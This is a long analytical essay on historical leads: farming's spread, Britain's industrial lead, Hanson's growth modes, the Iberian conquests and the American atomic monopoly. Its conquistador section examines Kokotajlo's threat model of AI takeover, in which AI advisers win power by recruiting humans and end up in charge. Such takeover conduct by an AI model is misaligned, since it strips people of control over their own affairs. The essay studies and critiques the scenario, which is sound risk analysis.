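If slightly more foragers had learned to farm, the genetic outcome would have been considerably different. Converts at the edge of the advance were well placed to have descendants in the land beyond it, so even a few could have a large genetic effect. In simulations on a simplified map, more than about three conversions a year per 1,000 farmers left farmers' ancestry below half across most of the area, although farmers' movement still drove nearly all of the advance. We can't tell from the estimates why so few foragers converted. They could reason as well as farmers could, so they must have lacked something else, perhaps land, livestock or any wish to farm.

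Foragers did much better in the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Olalde and colleagues found that people there still had about half their ancestry from hunter-gatherers some 3,000 years after such high levels had disappeared from most of Europe. All 43 men from the early and middle Neolithic whose Y chromosomes they examined carried forager lineages, but 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Forager communities had apparently taken in farming women, who may have brought the new skills. The marshes were poor for the usual kind of farming but rich in fish and game, so local people could take up farming slowly while keeping much of their old way of life.

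Farming did not protect its early adopters for long either. From about 2500 BC, a migration into Britain replaced 90 to 100 per cent of the existing farmers' ancestry. The migrants came mainly from this same region, whose people were by then mostly descended from herders of the eastern steppe.

### Winning through numbers

Europe's early farmers were probably less healthy than the foragers they displaced. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compares the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights their DNA would predict. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers. The sample included only 23 of those foragers, and after a further adjustment for ancestry the gap shrinks to 2.8 centimetres, which could be chance. But *Early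 Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a similar pattern in other skeletons, with stunted growth among early farmers in central and south-east Europe followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Farming could still spread if farmers raised more children. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers*, studied the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and begun to farm. Blood tests on 345 people showed more viral and worm infections in settled camps, and more children died there. But women who settled or farmed had enough extra births to end up with more surviving children.

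Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose a forager woman has 4.5 children, of whom 2 survive to adulthood, and a farming woman has 7, of whom 2.5 survive. The farmer loses a larger share of her children, 64 per cent against 56. Yet the number of foragers stays constant while the number of farmers grows by a quarter each generation, so after 250 years there are about nine times as many farmers as at the start.

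The biologist Ronald Fisher worked out in 1937 how fast such an advantage moves across a landscape. If a population grows at a rate *r* and its members scatter at random, its edge advances at a speed of

*v* = 2√(*rD*),

where *D* measures how far they scatter. LaPolice and colleagues' simulated people typically moved about 5 kilometres a year along each axis, which makes *D* 12.5 square kilometres a year. If they also grow in number by 2 per cent a year, the edge advances by 1 kilometre a year, as it did in Europe. Health affects the speed only through births, deaths and movement.

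Growth of this order is plausible. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a first stage in which early farming populations grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year, and a second in which disease and poor diets raised the death rate until growth stopped. At 1 per cent a year, a population grows twentyfold in about 300 years. LaPolice and colleagues assume that farmers lived about twenty times as densely as foragers. On that assumption, by the time farming had stopped making families larger, most farmers could not have gone back to foraging, because it would have fed only about one in twenty of them on the same land.

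The evidence on births is less clear. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimate from ancient cemeteries that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. The second figure is about as high as any population on record, so it is probably an overestimate. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,250 women from 27 present-day societies and found no consistent difference in fertility between farming and foraging societies. Individual women who farmed more did tend to have more children, but not in every society. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) has better evidence for prehistoric Europe, where both the ages at death of people buried in cemeteries and the number of dated sites indicate faster population growth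 after farming arrived.

Farmers therefore displaced foragers through population growth. Farming didn't make them cleverer, and it probably made many of them worse off. The same could happen with any technology that helps its users multiply or expand. People may have to adopt it to avoid being outnumbered, even if they would all have been happier without it.

### Britain's lead in industry

Industry displaced its rivals more through lower prices than through higher birth rates. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, Derbyshire, in 1771, and British factories were soon selling yarn and cloth more cheaply than hand-workers anywhere could. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages of world manufacturing.

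| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

At its peak, Britain made nearly a quarter of the world's manufactures with about 2.5 per cent of its people. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share in the newest industries was around two-thirds in the middle of the nineteenth century. But Britain overtook China as the largest manufacturer only around 1860, ninety years after Arkwright's mill, and held the lead for about thirty years, until the United States overtook it around 1890.

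Britain's lead in output per person lasted much longer. Macmillan's *National and International Variations* reproduces Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, on which Britain was barely ahead of Belgium in 1750, by 10 to 9. In 1860 Britain was more than twice as industrialised per head as any other country. By 1913 the United States had passed it, with 126 to Britain's 115, while Belgium had reached 88 and Germany 85.

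Britain's share of total world output never rose as high as its share of manufacturing. Angus Maddison estimated that it was about 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses an eightfold rise in this share as a guide to how far an AI leader's share might rise, but Maddison's figures show a rise that large only when counting from about 1500, long before Britain had factories.

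Parliament tried to keep the new techniques at home. From 1719 it punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for employers abroad, and from 1774 it restricted exports of textile machinery. Neither law worked very well. In 1783 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a copy of Arkwright's mill near Düsseldorf and named it Cromford after the original. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English mill and memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789. Within about a year he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824. It lifted the last restrictions on machinery exports in 1843, partly because British machine-makers wanted to sell to foreigners.

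Rivals thus copied the first mills within about twenty years but took more than a century to catch up with British industry as a whole. A mill was of limited use without cheap fuel, mechanics who could repair it and customers who could reach it. Coal output shows how slowly these conditions spread. According to the Modern History Sourcebook, Britain mined about 15 times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s and still about 1.5 times as much in the early 1900s. By 1913, though, Germany had 17.7 per cent of world industrial production and Britain had 14.0 per cent.

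Later industries also gave rivals a new chance to lead. William Perkin, an English chemist, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Britain's experience with cotton and steam was little help because the dye industry depended on trained research chemists, and Germany had many more of them.

### From industry to empire

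Industrial countries used their lead to rule other people. Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, 67 per cent in 1878 and over 84 per cent in 1914, according to figures the historian Daniel Headrick cites in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). These totals include independent countries that settlers founded, such as the United States. Headrick attributes much of the later expansion to steamships that could go up rivers, quinine that kept Europeans alive in malarial regions, and fast-firing guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and artillery killed around 10,000 men and lost about 50.

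But European empire began before industry. The Iberian conquests came more than two centuries earlier, and the East India Company won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757, before Arkwright had built any machines. Industry also did not guarantee victory. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with a large army and imported rifles. Buying weapons was much quicker than building the industry to make them, though a government needed a willing seller and enough organisation to use them.

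Japan is the most striking exception. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and in 1900 it still had only 2.4 per cent of world manufacturing, compared with Russia's 8.8. Its government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built a modern navy, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. By then it had also begun taking colonies. A late adopter at risk of being colonised could evidently become a colonial power in about fifty years.

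No industrial country ruled the others, even at the height of empire. The British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, but Britain could not have conquered Germany or the United States, and its rivals used the same techniques to seize territory for themselves. India became independent in 1947, and most other colonies followed within thirty years. The industrial powers often ruled their colonies brutally, but their rule depended on colonised peoples not having caught up.

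### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky about the rise of brains, used farming and industry to estimate what a further transition might look like. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats history as a series of periods, each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. His 2000 revision also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although brain size is not a measure of output.

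| Mode | Time for output (or brain size) to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 245 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times |

The model also has a measure of how abrupt each transition was. Suppose *x* is what the old way of living produces and *y* what the new way produces, each growing exponentially. Hanson takes total output to be

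(*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*).

If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two parts. If *a* is large, total output switches quickly to the faster-growing part, and if *a* is close to zero, growth picks up very gradually. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools. This agrees with the DNA evidence that farmers displaced foragers, and with the fact that industrial countries still need farms.

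If a new mode were faster than industry by one of the same three factors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, such a mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He suggested that computers able to replace most human labour might cause this. His dates are much less precise than his doubling times. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as earlier ones did, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. He got 2067 or 2075 with a different assumption about what stays the same.

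Three speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, especially when one of them comes from comparing brains with economies. The early figures are also weak. Most people lived near subsistence until recently, so early output is estimated mainly from population. Only two figures predate 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. An exponential curve can fit almost any two figures, so these can hardly show that the number of hunters grew at a constant rate.

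Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. His preferred version then forecast a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century. The actual rise was 37-fold, and the forecast was too low because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late. The model has since overestimated growth. The fitted curve implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. World growth would have to rise to about 12 per cent a year to match Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time for industry, and there has been little sign of such a rise.

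### Or did growth speed up smoothly?

A rival view is that there were no separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models an economy whose growth rate rises with its size, because more people and more wealth produce more inventions, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, output *y* then grows by

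*sy*^(1+*B*)

a year, where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. With *B* at zero, growth is exponential. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. On a graph with suitable scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" around a straight line.

Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many fit into about 63 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population is now a little over 8 billion, because its growth has been slowing since the late 1960s. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. He knows that infinite output is physically impossible,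 but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that output could greatly increase or collapse.

Hanson's model fits the past more closely than the best smooth curve he tried, with an average error of 1.7 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But it ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple smooth curve has three. Roodman's version allows for random shocks. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only about a fifth would if the model had the right amount of randomness. The reconstructed figures for early periods may be smoother than history was.

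Recent growth fits neither view well. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity grows by a similar amount each year rather than by a similar percentage. An economy that adds 2 units a year grows by 2 per cent when it produces 100 units and by only 1 per cent when it produces 200. Philippon also finds step changes, with the yearly additions becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but they are much smaller than Hanson's. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, add that professional forecasts fit additive growth better than exponential growth.

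The long record shows that growth rates can rise enormously. For most of history, growth was a small fraction of 3 per cent a year, which is hard to explain if 3 per cent is a law of nature. The record is much weaker evidence about how suddenly the rate can rise. I would put little weight on a doubling time of two weeks in particular, since it depends on dividing one uncertain number by another.

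### Who gained?

According to Popular Archaeology's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests*, farming became the main human way of life about 5,000 years ago, some 7,500 years after it first appeared. Crops and pasture now cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and foragers survive mainly where farming is difficult. By these measures, farming became ubiquitous, reshaped the land and displaced foraging, but its first adopters did not come to rule the world. The earliest states arose thousands of years after farming, and none of the regions where farming began has ever governed the rest. Farming began independently at least 11 times and had thousands of years to spread from each origin, so no group could keep it to itself.

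People who adopted farming gained mostly by having many descendants. Anatolian farmers' genes spread across Europe, but their great-grandchildren may well have eaten worse than the foragers they replaced. British workers waited decades for their share of the gains from industry. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages then began to catch up.

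Industry reshaped the world faster than farming had and displaced much of the world's hand manufacturing. Between 1750 and 1913, Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India. Industry also came closer than farming to giving its adopters rule over the world, although several countries shared that rule. In that period, whether a country industrialised made much more difference than whether it was first or an early follower. Germany's score of 85 in 1913 was about three-quarters of Britain's and more than forty times India's.

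Colonial rule probably made that gap harder to close. Germany and the United States protected their new factories with tariffs, but the British government of India kept tariffs low and let in cloth from Lancashire. Tariffs can't be the whole explanation, because Japan industrialized even though treaties kept its tariffs low until 1911. But Japan's government, unlike India's, didn't answer to London, so it could choose to spend money on factories, railways and engineers.

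Most late adopters eventually began to catch up. The economist Agustín Bénétrix and his co-authors found that less industrialised countries tended to increase manufacturing per head faster than the leaders between 1920 and 1990, most strongly from 1950 to 1973. China now makes close to 30 per cent of the world's manufactures, not far below its share in 1800, and Britain makes about 2 per cent, roughly its share in 1750.

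## Leads in weapons: the Iberian conquests and the American nuclear monopoly

China and India had more than a century to recover from Britain's lead in industry. The Aztec Empire, by contrast, lost its capital little more than two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 600 men and weapons that were better than the Aztecs' but far from unbeatable. The United States had a much larger lead in weapons between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

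### Three campaigns

Cortés sailed from Cuba against the governor's orders. The Aztec Empire had several million people, about 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Many of the empire's people resented the tribute they paid. On his way to Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, whom the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, then allied with them. He entered the capital in November 1519, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage within a week, and gave orders through him for several months.

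The governor then sent an army to arrest Cortés, who attacked it by surprise at night and recruited most of the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city revolted. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June 1520 and lost hundreds of men. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed them, but renewed the alliance in return for a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute. That autumn smallpox reached the capital and killed the new emperor. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships for the lake and an enormous allied army, and the city fell after eleven weeks.

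Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa, who had just beaten his half-brother in a civil war, came with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed them and seized him. Pizarro ruled through his prisoner for months, then killed him and entered the capital, Cuzco, with help from Inca factions and subject peoples. Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536. He wiped out four columns of reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and his successors held out in the mountains until 1572.

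The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque planned to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the ports it had to pass through rather than by conquering empires. He took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507, abandoned it within months and secured it only in 1515. In 1510 he took Goa, lost it and retook it.

| Target | Date | Europeans | Local allies | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
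| Goa (second attack) | 1510 | About 1,700 | At least 300 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Portuguese until 1961 |
| Malacca | 1511 | 900 to 1,500 | 200 to 800 | About 20,000 | Portuguese until 1641 |
| Aden | 1513 | About 1,000 | 400 | Unknown | Attack failed |
| Tenochtitlan | 1521 | About 1,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 | City fell |
| Cajamarca | 1532 | 168 | Few | Thousands of attendants, with an army nearby | Emperor captured |

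Most of the figures for defenders come from the winning side, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

### Kokotajlo's argument

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers the three conquerors' campaigns as counterexamples to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. The conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not vastly better. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought one another as well as the locals.

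In Kokotajlo's view, technology was probably not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He thinks the invaders also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports around Africa. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, whereas Atahualpa had apparently never heard of the Aztecs' fate.

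Kokotajlo describes the mechanism in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk he gave later that year. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, partly by winning battles and partly by looking like the leader everyone else is about to follow. He can fight his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. Growing from 600 men to an army of 100,000 takes between seven and eight doublings, so a conqueror who can double his following every few months doesn't need to start out strong.

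An AI takeover might therefore look more like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, than a war between humans and robots. If the advised group won, its advisers might end up in charge, relying on the humans who obeyed them to control the others. Kokotajlo thinks the AIs would need only about as large an advantage as the conquistadors had, not miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

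The size of that edge is open to dispute. Kokotajlo points out that Spaniards died in battle, that their guns were slow to reload, and that many of them swapped steel armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. But neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had iron, steel, warhorses or cannon, while Eurasians had been fighting with iron and cavalry for more than two thousand years. "Not that much better" therefore seems to understate the Spanish advantage in the Americas. The phrase fits the Indian Ocean better, where Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did, although Portuguese warships were generally superior.

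### Disease

Smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Africa are the most common alternative explanation for the conquests. People in the Americas had no immunity to them. Smallpox may have killed 40 per cent of the people in and around the Valley of Mexico within a year. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war was fought over the succession.

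Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, who attacked people with much the same immunities as his own men. He adds that Cortés had captured Moctezuma and was giving orders in Tenochtitlan months before smallpox arrived, and that the epidemic also killed Cortés's allies, including one of the Tlaxcalan leaders. Even if disease had reduced the Aztecs' strength by 90 per cent, he argues, Cortés would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times the size of his force instead of 10,000 times, which is still astonishing.

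This last reply assumes that a society's strength is proportional to its population. An epidemic that kills an emperor, his heir and many of his generals can weaken a society far more than the deaths alone would, because nobody knows whom to obey. Kokotajlo briefly accepted a version of this point and added the caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew the caveat after reading several books on the conquests.

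Afonso's success is good evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic, but he won much less. He captured coastal cities and never tried to take over a large inland state. He also had disorder to exploit, since Goa's ruler was ill and at war with his neighbours, and many of Malacca's merchants disliked their sultan. Together, the three campaigns suggest that a small force could capture a city or an emperor without the help of disease, but may well have needed it to turn that capture into an empire. Epidemics continued for generations, and by the early seventeenth century the population of central Mexico had fallen by perhaps 90 per cent, which would have made rebellion much harder.

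### Who conquered Mexico?

Historians also object to describing the winning side as a small group. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires. Matthew Restall (2003), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that they did. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he treats the conquest as in many respects "a civil war between natives". The army that besieged Tenochtitlan had 1,000 Spaniards and between 50,000 and 200,000 local allies, so only 0.5 to 2 per cent of the besiegers were Spanish.

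The allies had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy the Aztecs and found the Spaniards useful. Restall has come to regret the term "native allies", because local leaders often took the initiative in forming these alliances. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) complains that earlier historians had already dealt with most of the myths Restall discusses and that he sometimes attacks straw men. This criticism concerns his originality and doesn't change the numbers at Tenochtitlan.

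Kokotajlo can accept nearly all of this, since recruiting local allies is central to his account. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up in control. The Tlaxcalans had almost all the soldiers, so if they were using Cortés, they should have been able to get rid of him afterwards. Kokotajlo raises this puzzle himself and attributes the outcome partly to cunning but mostly to other factors that he does not identify.

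Spain probably contributed to the conquests, although Kokotajlo says they succeeded more or less without support from home. As Restall stresses, the conquistadors were more free agents than royal soldiers. But Cortés landed with about 600 men, lost somewhere between 450 and 860 in the flight from Tenochtitlan, and still had about 1,000 for the siege, so roughly a thousand more must have joined him. Many had come to arrest him, and others came on ships bound for a failed settlement further up the coast. He was lucky to get them, but that luck depended on Spain's existing colonies in the Caribbean, which kept sending people. Perhaps a quarter of a million Spaniards had crossed the Atlantic by 1600. The Tlaxcalans could not cut off these reinforcements or attack the ports they came from.

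Spanish control also spread slowly. One of Restall's seven myths is that the Spaniards soon completed the conquest. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala first sided with the invaders and then rebelled twice, and the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. Even in central Mexico, the Spaniards left many local rulers in place and collected tribute through them. Kokotajlo replies that the important moment is when resistance becomes hopeless, not when the conquerors finish imposing their will. If nobody could have driven the Spaniards out of Mexico after 1521, the Aztecs had lost their chance by then, even if many villages barely noticed the change for decades. This seems right, and it is the more worrying way to think about AI, but it is hard to apply because people at the time can't easily tell when the last chance has passed.

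### Conquerors who failed

Kokotajlo's three examples may be cherry-picked, since anyone who looks for small forces that won great victories will find some. He replies that the three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades, which would be a strange coincidence if they were merely lucky. He also says that he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro at first, predicted that there would be similar cases, and then found Afonso.

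That was a reasonable test for other successes, but it did not measure how often such attempts succeeded. When a listener at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. Some failures were more informative than these. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had lost his army to Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, of whom only a handful survived. Hernando de Soto marched through what is now the southern United States with more than 600 men from 1539 to 1542 and conquered nothing. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, crossed the snowbound Andes hoping to seize the north of the Inca empire, but found that another Spaniard had got there first.

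The Portuguese record is just as mixed. Afonso barely survived an attack on Calicut in 1510. He also failed at Aden, which left the Red Sea route open, so he never completed the plan that Kokotajlo says he finished by 1513. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. According to Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*, Portugal and the Habsburg rulers of Spain both committed huge numbers of men and large sums of money to North Africa and gained little, and the Omanis took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698.

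In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. London Review Bookshop's summary gives his three explanations for their expansion: they deferred to strong Asian and African states, disease helped them in the Americas, and they controlled the sea by default because the great land powers cared little about it. The third explanation is incomplete. In 1509 several Muslim powers and Calicut sent a joint fleet against the Portuguese at Diu and lost. In 1570 the Sultan of Bijapur brought an army of perhaps 100,000 to retake Goa, and a few thousand defenders held out for almost a year until he gave up. But Sharman's account explains why Portugal, with the same advantages everywhere, took islands and harbours in Asia and left the inland empires alone.

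The conquistadors did best against centralised empires with resentful subjects. By capturing the emperor they gained a working government, and the subjects supplied an army. They did much worse where there was no emperor to capture, as among the Maya, in North America and in southern Chile, where the Mapuche kept their independence throughout Spanish rule. Kokotajlo wrote down his expectations in *predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading William Prescott's long nineteenth-century history of Mexico and Peru, and concluded from the history that Cortés had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox. Prescott founded the tradition of heroic storytelling that Dyck criticises, so he is not the most reliable source on how much the Spaniards owed to their own cunning. Still, a 10 per cent chance would refute the claim that a small group can never achieve such a conquest.

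### The atomic monopoly

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each. It also had an economy nearly three times the size of the Soviet Union's, and its cities were out of reach of Soviet bombers. But declassified American figures and later estimates of the Soviet stockpile show that there were few bombs, so the American lead was smaller in practice than on paper.

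| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
| Soviet bombs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | About 5 |

Even these figures overstate the early arsenal's strength. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none of the bombs in the stockpile up to mid-1948 was assembled, and that putting one together took 39 men more than two days. Each weighed about 4.5 tonnes. Only about 30 aircraft, all from one unit in New Mexico, could carry them, and these aircraft needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. President Truman did not learn the size of the stockpile until April 1947, and was shocked by how small it was.

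American planners doubted that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But they did not think it would force the Soviet Union to surrender or prevent the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years of the end of the Second World War.

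Stalin blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949 even though only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have restrained Stalin, who did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, but it did not make him give up eastern Europe.

### Offers and threats

The United States proposed to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once these controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

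The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. Baruch's plan would have required it to open itself to inspection and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas under the Soviet plan the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked it. Better terms might not have helped much, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had little reason to trust an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a majority.

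Others wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if they refused.

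Truman's government never adopted any of these proposals. Many officials found the idea of starting such a war repugnant. They also expected Soviet troops to overrun western Europe in response, so the United States would have ended up bombing the countries it was trying to protect or fighting its way back through them.

### How the monopoly ended

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in Kazakhstan that closely copied the American one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the design in 1945. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, had also passed on information. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. By 1951 it had tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, so it could probably have built a bomb without spying.

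The Americans had also given away the most valuable secret by showing at Hiroshima that a bomb would work. After that, the Soviet Union's main problem was finding enough uranium. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had warned that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years, which proved almost exactly right. Groves thought it might take up to twenty years, and only weeks before the first Soviet test the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

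The United States had very little time to use its monopoly. It did not have the 133 bombs that the 1949 plan called for until sometime between mid-1948 and mid-1949, at most a little more than a year before the Soviet test. Yet the shortage was partly a choice. After the war, many scientists left the weapons laboratories, production slowed, and nobody treated building a larger stockpile as an emergency. A government determined to rule the world would presumably have built bombs faster.

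Unwillingness also explains more of what happened later. The United States kept its lead after its monopoly ended in 1949. It had about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union in 1950, and still had roughly eight times as many during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. By then even a small retaliation would have killed millions of Americans, so the ratio mattered much less than whether any Soviet missiles would survive a first attack.

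### Slow spread, early rivals

Atomic weapons spread slowly after the Soviet Union acquired them. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel probably had its first by 1967 but has never admitted it. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now, more than eighty years after Hiroshima.

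The basic physics has been public for most of that time. The bottleneck is making highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons also chose not to, because an ally promised to protect them or because they had joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Physical bottlenecks and agreements can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades.

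But they held back weaker countries, and a country that hopes to rule through a monopoly has to exclude its strongest rival, which usually has the most scientists, the most money and the strongest motive to copy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and it made little difference to American power that Portugal and Peru never did. Nor has a nuclear arsenal guaranteed victory over countries without one, as the American defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan show.

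### When a military lead became rule

Ruling people requires a kind of force that can be used on a small scale. A few hundred armed Spaniards could guard an emperor, protect a friendly chief or punish a village that withheld tribute. The United States could have destroyed Moscow with an atomic bomb, but it could not have used one to govern the city or collect taxes there. It also relied on troops to rule Japan after dropping atomic bombs on it. They occupied the country after its government had surrendered, and they ruled until 1952 largely through Japanese officials, with the emperor still on his throne.

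Conquerors also needed help from inside, because even with far better weapons, an invader has a much harder task subduing a whole society than recruiting half of it to fight the rest. The Aztecs' neighbours, such as Tlaxcala, had large armies and many grievances against them. Partisans in Ukraine and the Baltic states were fighting Soviet rule in the late 1940s, but they were too few and too isolated to give an American invasion similar help.

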